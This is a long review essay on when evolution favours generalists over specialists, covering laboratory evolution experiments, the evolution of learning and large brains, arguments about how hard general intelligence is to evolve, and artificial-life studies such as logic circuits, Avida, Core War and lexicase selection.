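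*Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations of Drosophila* (2014) reports on 20 fruit fly populations kept for three years at temperatures that were constant, varied over time or varied from place to place. Flies from populations whose temperature varied over time laid more eggs than the others at every temperature tested. But constant temperatures did not produce the expected specialists, and variation between places did not produce the expected generalists, according to the summary published with the data.

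### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

A varied habitat can affect how two species evolve in response to each other. In *Spatial heterogeneity lowers rather than increases host–parasite specialization*, Hesse, Best and colleagues (2015) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each population consisted of two cultures, whose nutrient media were either identical or differed tenfold in concentration. About every 13 generations, the team exchanged 1% or 50% of the organisms between the two cultures.

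Specialisation was lower in the varied habitats than in the uniform ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since each medium should favour its own kinds of bacteria and phage. After about 65 generations, they tested ten phages from each population against ten bacteria. Specialisation, measured as the extent to which different phages infected different bacteria, was 0.075 and 0.084 in the two uniform habitats and 0.036 and 0.034 in the varied ones.

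Hesse and colleagues suggest that varied habitats favoured generalist phages, and they built a model to see whether this was plausible. Suppose a specialist phage spreads at rate β_S on its own host and at a fraction σ of that rate on the other host. A generalist that spreads at rate β_G on both hosts can displace two such specialists if

β_G > β_S(1 + σ)/2

The generalist needs at least 68% of the specialist's rate when the hosts are similar and σ is 0.37, but only 50% when the hosts are so different that a specialist on one can't infect the other at all. Different media make the bacteria diverge, which would make it easier for a generalist phage to take over.

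The experiment only partly supports this explanation. Phages in the varied habitats became less specialised, but they did not infect measurably more of the bacteria on average. The share they infected was between 38% and 55% in all four treatments, with no significant difference between treatments.

### Is generality ever free?

Bono and colleagues reviewed 40 evolution experiments in 2017. According to Fasanello and colleagues' summary, trade-offs were absent more often when conditions varied over time than when they varied between places, and more often in short experiments than in long ones. The effect of duration fits Visher and Boots's point that a trade-off may appear only once a population is well adapted.

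Experiments on *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, support this. In *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution of Tetrahymena thermophila*, populations spent 4,000 generations at a constant 24°C or 37°C, and all grew faster than their ancestors at both temperatures. The populations from 37°C improved slightly more at 24°C than those that evolved there (191% against 187%). *Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila*, an earlier report on this kind of experiment, partly explains why. The ancestors had come from the wild fairly recently, so many early gains were adaptations to laboratory life that helped at any temperature. After about 2,000 generations, the populations at 24°C began to adapt more specifically to that temperature. Bennett and Lenski's *E. coli*, by contrast,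 came from a line that had already spent 2,000 generations in the laboratory, so it probably had fewer general improvements left to make.

Generalists may also have disadvantages that researchers did not measure. According to *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a review of selection experiments, the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* evolved into a temperature generalist that performed at least as well as specialists. It also coped better with some new stresses, but it became less invasive and less able to cause disease. Measuring only its growth at different temperatures would have missed these losses. Constant conditions can also hide losses. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* describes bacteria that came to need citrate to grow at their best on glucose. Their usual medium contains citrate, so tests in it would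 not reveal this dependence.

Small fitness disadvantages are hard to detect. Fasanello and colleagues could reliably detect a fitness change in a single yeast lineage only if it was larger than about 2.2%. Yet if a type had a 1% disadvantage in every generation, its ratio to a competitor would fall to 0.7% of the starting value after 500 generations.

However, when a specialist loses an ability, it does not always mean that keeping the ability would have made it worse at its specialty. In *Constraints in temperature adaptation reinforce differences in thermal niche*, lines of the soil bacterium *Bacillus mycoides* selected at 30°C got worse at 15°C without getting any better at 30°C. Other losses do seem to come from trade-offs. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, followed 12 populations for 20,000 generations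 at a constant 37°C and attributed their specialisation mainly to trade-offs rather than to the decay of unused abilities.

The disadvantage of generality therefore seems to vary. The yeast lineages above the line are good evidence that breadth need not reduce performance in the conditions tested, but they don't show that breadth has no other disadvantages or that none would appear later.

### Which predictions survived?

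The best-supported prediction is that variation over time favours generalists more than variation between places does. The fruit fly results and Bono's review are both consistent with it. The results from yeast in copper also give some support to the claim that specialists can outcompete generalists by adapting faster.

Levins's trade-off curve describes the limits on a population well, but it is a poor guide to how the population evolves before reaching them. Many experimental populations seem to have started well inside the curve, where they could improve in both conditions.

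His conclusion that uncertainty broadens niches remains unsettled. *Evolution of thermal performance curves* reports that *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, evolved into a generalist under random daily temperature changes and did at least as well as the specialists. But Lambros and colleagues found fewer generalists under random changes, though their random regime also required less growth. The phage experiment did not show that more migration favours generalists either, since exchanging 50% of the organisms led to about as much specialisation as exchanging 1%.

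These predictions are all about breadth, and there is little evidence that varied conditions prepare organisms for new ones. The *Serratia* generalists coped with stresses they had not met before. But when Bennett and Lenski moved their *E. coli* lines to 20°C, the lines that had alternated between 32°C and 42°C adapted no better than the lines that had evolved at constant temperatures.

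## When does evolution favour learning and large brains, and was human intelligence a likely result?

An animal that learns can cope with things none of its ancestors met, such as a new fruit or a new predator. Learning is therefore one way evolution can produce generalisation as well as breadth. Yet many animals learn little, and only humans do advanced mathematics. Biologists want to know in which environments the benefits of learning outweigh its disadvantages, which environments favour large brains, and how likely evolution was to produce human intelligence.

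### Steady lives in a changing world

In the early 1990s the behavioural ecologist David Stephens modelled how different kinds of environmental change affect the evolution of learning. In his model, evolution favours learning when the environment differs between generations but stays fairly stable within a lifetime. If conditions stay the same from one generation to the next, inborn behaviour works well and learning adds little. If they change constantly within a lifetime, what an animal learns soon goes out of date.

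A simplified example shows why. Suppose an animal feeds for ten days, and each day either red or blue berries are nutritious. Over the long run, red berries are nutritious on a share f of days, so an animal that always eats red succeeds on that share of its days. A learner eats red on the first day and then whichever colour was nutritious the day before. If the nutritious colour stays the same from one day to the next with probability s, the learner succeeds on (f + 9s)/10 of its days.

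| Pattern of change | f | s | Fixed preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is right every day, in every generation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One colour is right for a whole lifetime, and each is equally likely | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance decides the right colour afresh each day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learner does better whenever s is greater than f, meaning that yesterday's conditions predict today's better than ancestry does. If learning carries any fitness penalty, the learner does worse in the first and last cases.

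In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested this idea on fruit flies over 30 generations. She separately varied how consistently the same action was best and how reliably experience pointed to the best action, which correspond roughly to f and s. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, so more change does not by itself favour learning.

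Such experiments are rare. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that few hard facts were available about how learning evolves. A decade later, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, still called direct tests difficult, and noted that the definition of "change" varies between models.

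### What learning costs

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, compared fruit flies that repeatedly had to learn with genetically similar flies that did not. The flies that had to learn laid fewer eggs, which is a disadvantage of using the ability to learn. Simply having the ability may also be a disadvantage. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well early in life, although the difference disappeared with age.

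Better learning can evolve without such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* examined parasitic wasps that researchers had bred for fast learning. Within ten generations, the wasps readily formed associations between cues and rewards, with only modest trade-offs and brains no larger than those of the control wasps.

Learning may also be hard to evolve even in environments where it would be useful once it worked. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulated animals that gave up foraging time to learn. Their randomly wired brains could not use experience at first, so selection could reduce the learning period to zero before learning became useful. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the period at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations. When they then let it evolve, learning persisted in a broad range of conditions.

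### Many challenges, a few at a time

Stephens's condition requires change between generations. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) showed that learning can evolve without such change if an animal faces more challenges than it can store inborn responses to.

The animal in their model has m memory slots. An inborn slot always gives the correct response to one challenge, such as a particular predator. A learning slot is less accurate, but the animal can reuse it for whatever challenges it meets. The environment contains N challenges, which arrive in batches of B. At each step, a new batch replaces the current one with probability γ.

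Suppose every slot is inborn at first. Replacing one of them with a learning slot pays if

P(N − m + 1)(L − U) > C − U

where C is the payoff for a correct inborn response, L for a learned response and U for a guess. P is the probability of meeting the same challenge twice in a row, which equals γ/N + (1 − γ)/B. The left side grows with the number of challenges that have no inborn response, while the right side is the price of giving up one inborn response.

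Learning spreads if the environment contains at least 53 challenges, assuming 20 slots, payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1, batches of ten, and an even chance of a new batch at each step. But if all the challenges come in a single batch, learning never spreads, however many there are, because the animal forgets each response before it can use it again.

In this model, two features of an environment favour learning: a large number of tasks over a lifetime, and enough repetition within each period for experience to be useful. Dridi and Lehmann therefore predict better learning in species that live long, range widely and can distinguish many things with their senses. Their case for learning is cautious because they assume that inborn responses are always correct.

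### Habitat, diet or company?

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so biologists have looked for benefits that could make a large brain worthwhile. A variable habitat may favour animals that find new ways to feed. Animals that eat fruit may need to remember where the trees are and when each one ripens, and animals that live in large groups may need to keep track of allies and rivals.

Birds provide some of the best evidence on whether variable habitats select for large brains. In 2016, Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,200 species and found that those in more variable environments tended to have larger brains for their body size. But in 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found that larger brains had often evolved before the birds moved into variable habitats. Large brains did seem to help there, since populations of large-brained birds were steadier when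 conditions changed.

The primate evidence is less consistent. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues studied more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than several measures of social life. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton reanalysed two large data sets the same year. They also found that brain size was linked to diet and the size of an animal's range, and saw little sign that group size had an effect. But their results differed between the data sets, even when both contained the same species.

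Later work did not settle the matter. In 2019, Andreas Wartel and colleagues tried every combination of six common explanations and found that the conclusion depended on which ones they included. In 2023, Mark Grabowski and colleagues found effects of both diet and social life. In their analysis, a shift to eating leaves was associated with smaller brains, perhaps because leaves take a lot of energy to digest.

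Comparisons across species cannot easily identify the cause. Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so a hundred species may represent far fewer independent cases. The possible causes also tend to occur together. For example, fruit-eating primates often travel further than leaf-eaters. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since learning improved in the wasps without an increase in brain size.

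Some researchers have therefore counted instances of flexible behaviour instead. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) cites work by Louis Lefebvre and colleagues, who collected reports of birds feeding in ways highly unusual for their species. House sparrows had triggered the sensors of automatic doors at a bus station, for instance, and crows had used cars to crack palm nuts. Taxonomic groups with relatively larger forebrains had more such reports. Simon Reader and Kevin Laland found a similar association in primates between innovation and the relative size of brain regions involved in complex behaviour. How often a species learned socially did not depend on the size of its social groups, which Chiappe and MacDonald take as support for explanations based on foraging.

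They also connect human brain growth with climate. Over the past million years, parts of Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades, and the largest increases in brain size in the human lineage coincided with the largest climate swings. This fits the idea that people adapted to unpredictability, but the evidence comes from one lineage, and other parts of its way of life were changing in the same period.

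### One general mechanism or many special ones?

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which solves one kind of problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. One module might detect cheating, for example, and another recognise faces.

They give three main arguments against a mind built only from general mechanisms. First, natural selection can build a complex mechanism only for conditions that recur over many generations. Second, a general problem-solver with no built-in goals would face endless possible actions and have no way to recognise success. Third, they expect general mechanisms to be weak because "jacks of all trades are masters of none".

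Chiappe and MacDonald agree that modules suit stable problems, such as finding one's way in three-dimensional space, and that humans could not have evolved as purely general problem-solvers. But they think that motives such as hunger solve the problem of endless choice. Hunger sets the goal but not the method, so a child can cry, copy a sibling or devise a plan to get food. Any mechanism that helps a child get food more often will then spread, however general it is.

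This also answers the argument about recurrence. Selection can favour an ability to solve new problems as long as such problems come up often enough for the ability to improve fitness overall, even if no particular problem recurs.

Their example is the raven. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings, a setup wild ravens would not normally encounter. To get the meat, a bird had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat. Some ravens did this suddenly, without gradual trial and error, and others never managed it. Each movement may have been inborn, but the sequence was new.

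The raven experiment is also compatible with a mind full of modules, provided that the animal can combine them flexibly. Evidence from flies is mixed too. In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä made either smells or colours a reliable guide for 40 generations. The flies learned better about whichever had been reliable, so selection produced partly specialised learning. But flies that researchers bred to avoid a bitter food when laying eggs also became better at avoiding an odour paired with a mechanical shock, so improvement at one learning task carried over to another.

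Human learning may differ from that of other animals in the kind of thing people learn. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and could help plan another town's streets. According to the page, though, no mature formal theory explains what makes minds general in this way.

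### Ngo's case that general intelligence is hard to reach

Selection for learning does not necessarily produce human-level intelligence. In a 2020 essay, Ngo asks whether environments that readily produce it are common (the easy-path hypothesis) or rare (the hard-path hypothesis). People often favour the easy-path view because evolution produced humans without anyone designing an environment for that purpose.

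Ngo replies that human ancestors may have had an unusual combination of advantages. He lists large groups, the calories in cooked meat, the need to coordinate hunts, sexual selection, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching and of detecting people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If general intelligence required all of these, designing an environment that produces it could be difficult.

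The strength of this argument depends on how many of the traits were necessary. Suppose that each of the ten occurs independently in a quarter of animal lineages. If all ten were necessary, only about one lineage in a million would have them, but if only three particular traits were necessary, one in 64 would. The traits are not actually independent, since, for example, long childhoods make teaching more useful. Nobody knows which of them mattered, and Ngo expects his list is incomplete.

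He then imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, with no increase in the brain's size, weight or energy use, and letting only its brain evolve for about a hundred million years without human interference. Almost any species would gain new skills useful in its own surroundings. On the easy-path view, many would also reach general intelligence.

Ngo expects that most animals would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, even if large brains had no drawbacks. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from language, and many have bodies unsuited to complex tools. Others might soon become so good at exploiting other species that further intelligence would bring little benefit. The thought experiment ignores the drawbacks of large brains to isolate which abilities the environment favours. No one can run it, so Ngo's answer is a judgement.

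AI developers have some advantages over evolution, such as being able to give a system huge amounts of text so that it does not have to invent language. But Ngo thought other features would be harder to supply. Even advanced video games allow much less flexible use of objects than hands do, and a system might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically in a general way. He added that people who believe they have found the right set of tasks should ask how they differ from earlier researchers who believed the same.

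### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Any species able to ask how easily evolution produces general intelligence must have arisen where evolution succeeded in producing it. Human existence may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that evolution can do this without too much difficulty. This is an observation-selection effect, in which the evidence available to observers depends on the conditions that allow them to exist.

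Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast a scenario in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

Whether our existence favours the easy scenario depends on a disputed question about probability. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, and heads and tails remain equally likely. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers like you, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

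The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the easy scenario, because that scenario contains far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone does not distinguish the two scenarios, so we need other evidence to tell which is more likely.

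Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is one source of evidence about whether intelligence was likely. Observers will always find that the steps towards intelligence happened in their own ancestry, but those steps need not have happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose lineage separated about 100 million years ago, also evolved impressive intelligence. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

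These cases are good evidence that complex learning is not extremely hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could not extend further, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. The lineages may also have shared some luck, since nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible.

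No other living lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence for the hard-path view than it seems. The first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so, as humans may have done by occupying the niche and driving other species extinct.

The timing of our evolution also counts against intelligence evolving very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. On Earth it took over four billion years, most of the time that the planet is likely to remain habitable.

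The timing of human evolution also counts against a long series of very unlikely steps. Suppose intelligence required n steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than Earth's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that succeed, those with many steps usually do so near the end. Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, and with 20, only about 1%. The same model suggests at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, it limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step could still have been extraordinarily unlikely.

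Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence is mixed but perhaps moderately supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. Ngo is more cautious, noting that even his thought experiment is open to the same selection effect, because other animals share much of our ancestry. For example, if sexual selection helped produce general intelligence, many animals would have that advantage, but an AI system in training would not have it by default.

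### How readers replied to Ngo

One reader objected that environments were not what held AI back. The reader argued that the lack of a good simulator had never stopped anyone from mastering Go, and that researchers already had plenty of games their programs could not play well. Ngo replied that he was asking a different question, which was whether other environments would have brought AI much closer to general intelligence. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

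Another reader argued that evolution faced a problem that AI developers could avoid. Language is useful only if others already speak and understand it, so it is hard to evolve from nothing. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had acquired many human-like concepts by learning to predict text. The reader thought a better architecture, trained on the same text, might learn to reason. Ngo accepted the point about language and revised his essay, but he suspected that training on text alone might not produce reasoning. He thought GPT-3, like chess programs, was evidence that a system could do very well at its task without becoming generally intelligent, though he considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence.

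The newsletter's summariser changed his view more. The hard-path hypothesis had been one of his main reasons for expecting advanced AI later than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3's generality made him think that designing a suitable environment might not be so hard, so he came to expect advanced AI sooner. Ngo also took GPT-3 as evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. But GPT-3 learned from text that people had written, so its success is weak evidence about how often general intelligence would arise in environments without such text.

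## What do evolving computer programs show about changing goals and arms races?

Fasanello and colleagues left open how their best yeast lineages had succeeded, because they had not tested each mutation in each condition. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in computer programs, can do this routinely. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) explain that programs are useful because generations pass in seconds and experimenters can control conditions exactly, replay any lineage's history, and test the effect of every possible single mutation in a program.

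### Goals that share parts

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits towards goals that kept changing but always consisted of the same kinds of sub-goal. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used the same approach and then gave the circuits goals that had not appeared earlier in their evolution.

The circuits consist of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A string of bits specifies the wiring, mutations change the string, and the most accurate circuits leave the most offspring. One goal was

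(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Another goal replaced the first XOR with EQ, which gives 1 if the inputs match. The goal switched every 20 generations, and each run lasted 100,000 generations.

A circuit's fitness is the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gives the right answer. These two goals require different answers on eight of the 16, so a perfect circuit for one scores 50% on the other, and no circuit can average more than 75% over both. Because the inputs don't indicate which goal applies, an individual circuit could not be a good generalist here.

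The populations evolved specialists that could easily turn into one another. Each circuit had a separate section, or module, for each sub-goal, and one or two mutations were usually enough to turn an XOR module into an EQ module. Populations often adapted to a returning goal within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved towards a constant goal had no such modules. When their goal changed, even to one with the same sub-goals, they needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

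To test for generalisation, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of circuits that had evolved under changing goals and under constant goals, set a new goal, and recorded which group's descendants took over. The circuits evolved under changing goals won about 75% of the contests when the new goal combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, and about 70% when one sub-goal was entirely new. Their advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal. When the new goal was chosen at random, the two groups won about equally often.

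The circuits had therefore adapted to a family of goals in which one function combines a result from x and y with a result from w and z. Less than 1% of the possible functions of four inputs (520 of 65,536) have this form. Simulated RNA molecules that evolved towards target shapes generalised less. Molecules that evolved under changing goals won about 68% of contests over new combinations of parts, but had no clear advantage when one part of the shape was new.

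Switching between goals with no shared parts had much less effect. When the goals were randomly chosen functions, populations typically found no solution that could adapt quickly to both. Some pairs of unrelated goals happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations evolved to switch between them, but these populations generally adapted very poorly to new goals.

The flexible circuits usually contained more gates than the best circuits for a constant goal. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and slightly penalised large circuits, the flexibility disappeared within a few tens of generations.

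### When evolution overfits

In machine learning, a system overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* that evolution can also overfit, and that the same remedies should work.

They simulated a network of genes that controls the development of an insect-like body. The body has four features, such as forewings, and each feature has two useful states. Eight combinations of these states formed the family of targets, but selection favoured only three of them, in turn. After 24 million generations, they started the network from random levels of gene activity and recorded which bodies it produced.

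| Target changes every | Bodies the network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One compromise with the commonest features, matching none of the three targets |
| 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three other members of the family |
| 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| 4 million generations | The first target only |

No rate of change produced all eight members of the target family. At a moderate rate, the match to the three training targets kept improving, while the match to the whole family improved at first and then got worse, as is usual in overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the decline. A fitness penalty for strong connections between genes prevented the decline, but evolution still could not produce one member of the family.

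A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best, and the network then produced all eight bodies. This is probably because three examples contain coincidences, such as two features that happen to appear together. A connection that records a coincidence helps with only some targets, so its benefit may not outweigh the penalty, whereas a connection that holds a single feature together helps with all of them. The penalty had to be moderate, because the network learned nothing when it was too large. It suited this problem especially well because the team had made the features independent of one another.

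A penalty on connections can produce modular networks even when goals don't change. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 article, describes an experiment in which Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved neural networks to recognise objects on the two halves of an eight-pixel "retina". Selection for accuracy alone produced tangled networks that adapted slowly to new environments. Adding selection for fewer connections produced modular ones.

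This seems to conflict with Parter's finding that a preference for small circuits destroyed flexibility under a constant goal. Different penalties may explain the conflict. A penalty on gates favours circuits that use one gate for several purposes, while a penalty on connections discourages wiring between parts that could work separately. If so, pressure for simplicity can favour either general or narrow designs, depending on what the penalty applies to.

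### Mutating back and forth, or sensing the change

Avida is a virtual world of self-copying programs that compete for space. Programs that perform rewarded logic tasks run faster and so leave more copies. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved these programs in two alternating environments, each rewarding tasks that the other penalised. The programs could not sense which environment they were in, so their lineages could adapt only by mutation.

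After about 30,000 generations, the team took the most common program from each population and made every version of it that differed by one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They then counted how many were perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The median count was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300, and one when it had stayed constant. When the rewarded tasks had changed at random, the median was only 16. Lineages whose environment had switched every 30 generations had evolved programs that small mutations could change back and forth between two specialised forms.

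This helped only with familiar environments. When Kumawat and colleagues moved the programs to an environment with 127 new tasks, they did about equally well regardless of their history. In a second set of experiments, the mutation rate could also evolve. All populations started with the same rate, but those whose environment switched every 30 generations evolved a rate about 125 times as high as those in a constant environment. In the new environment, descendants of the populations from the switching environment performed a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. When the team gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the first set of experiments, the same differences appeared. The advantage on new tasks therefore came from trying more variants and had little to do with what the programs had retained from past environments.

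The severity of the changes also matters. In the Avida experiment by Canino-Koning and colleagues, performing one difficult task multiplied a program's speed by 32 during half of each cycle. In the other half, the mild version gave no reward for the task and the harsh version divided speed by 32. Populations in the harsh version became very good at losing and regaining the task. But new lineages replaced the rest of the population an average of 88 times per run, compared with 21 in the mild version, so the harsh version left much less genetic variety. When the team introduced 75 new tasks, populations from the mild version adapted faster.

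Kumawat's team tested new tasks on descendants of a single program from each population, whereas Canino-Koning's team kept whole populations. Starting from a single program removed any advantage from variety within the population, which may be why alternating environments gave no advantage in Kumawat's experiment unless mutation rates could evolve.

Avida programs can also be plastic if the researcher gives them suitable instructions. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (2022) reports that Avida's language includes instructions that change which parts of a program run in response to the environment. However, *avidaR* (2023) reports that plasticity reduces viability and lengthens the time a program takes to copy itself.

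Switching by mutation avoids that drawback, but each change of environment then kills part of the population or slows its growth. If there is a reliable cue, sensing should therefore have the greatest advantage over mutation when the environment changes often. Kumawat's organisms could respond only by mutating back and forth, so their behaviour does not show that mutation is better than sensing.

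### An arms race in Core War

In an arms race, the goal changes because opponents improve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior tries to make its opponents crash, for example by writing a fatal instruction where they will execute it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

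Every moment of a battle is worth the same number of points, which the surviving warriors share equally. If a battle between two warriors is worth two points in total, a warrior that crashes its rival halfway through gets 1.5 points and the rival gets 0.5. Warriors therefore score more by surviving longer and by eliminating others sooner.

The procedure starts with one warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the search keeps those that do best against the starting warrior. The winner joins the list of opponents. In the second round, the search is for a warrior that does well against both predecessors, and each later round adds another opponent. Earlier warriors never change. To preserve variety within each round, the search groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each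 type.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs in a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 283 (96.3%) of these warriors. But each program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so selection against one fixed opponent had produced specialists.

The team then ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. They defined a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied one-on-one, averaging each result over 20 battles with random starting positions. Average generality rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 85%, but the team chose it as an example of strong performance, so its results don't represent the average.

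Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, increasingly doing well and badly against the same human-written opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. At the observed rate, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds.

Two controls help to explain the results. In one, each new warrior faced only the most recent winners. Generality rose even when warriors faced only the last winner, so a changing opponent was enough to increase generality. Facing more past winners mainly reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using ten past winners instead of one reduced these cycles by 77%. The other control removed the mechanism that preserved variety, and the search then found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

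Neither control ran the search against one fixed opponent for as many steps as all the rounds combined. Later warriors also started from earlier winners, so longer search could explain some of the gain in generality. Still, generality rose with only one opponent at a time, which is good evidence that selecting for it does not require a wide set of tasks at once, as long as the tasks change and earlier skills carry over.

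These results do not contradict Whitlock's claim that arms races favour specialists, because his argument concerns opponents that keep evolving. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a 2015 study of a simulated arms race between hosts and parasites, also found no increase in modularity under any of the settings tested.

### Choosing specialists as parents

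In the examples so far, programs that did well against everything they faced had the advantage. Lexicase selection, a method for evolving programs, is designed to give specialists a chance to become parents too. To choose each parent, the computer shuffles the test cases and keeps only the programs that do best on the first one. If several remain, it compares them on the second case, and so on until one is left (Spector, Ding and Boldi, 2023, *Particularity*).

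In the following invented example, the numbers are errors, so lower is better.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Selection by average score would choose C. Lexicase selection never does, because either A or B beats it on whichever test comes first. The aim is still a program that passes every test. C may be close to the best that its design allows, while A and B each contain a complete solution to half the problem, and their descendants might combine these solutions.

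According to Spector and colleagues, lexicase selection has solved some problems that selection on a single overall score could not, and its use of specialists appears to contribute to this success. But it can rely too heavily on specialists when errors are continuous numbers, because exact ties are rare and a single test often decides which program is selected. The search then gets little guidance towards programs that do well on everything. A modified version solves this by also keeping programs that are nearly as good as the best.

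Changing the tests in each generation can also help. On the Fizz Buzz programming exercise, 13 of 100 runs with the full set of tests found a program that also passed new tests. With a random 5% of the tests in each generation, 64 did, and with a 5% sample chosen to cover different kinds of behaviour, up to 95 did. The smaller samples also saved computing time, which the researchers used for longer searches, so changing the tests explains only part of the improvement.

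Lexicase selection has also improved image classifiers slightly. Researchers trained several copies of a neural network on different examples, then used the method to choose which copy to continue from. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points for six of seven network designs and fell for the seventh.

Under lexicase selection, the best parents need not be the best final program. A population can keep several specialists during the search for a generalist, and selecting on average performance may discard specialists needed to produce one.

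### What recurs, and what small worlds leave out

A moderate pace of change worked best in several of these experiments, but "moderate" meant 30 generations in Avida and tens of thousands in the gene network, where mutations to the connections were tiny. The outcome seems to depend on how long a goal lasts compared with the time a population needs to adapt to it. If the goal lasts too long, the population loses its other abilities. If it changes too soon, selection favours a compromise or the population cannot keep up.

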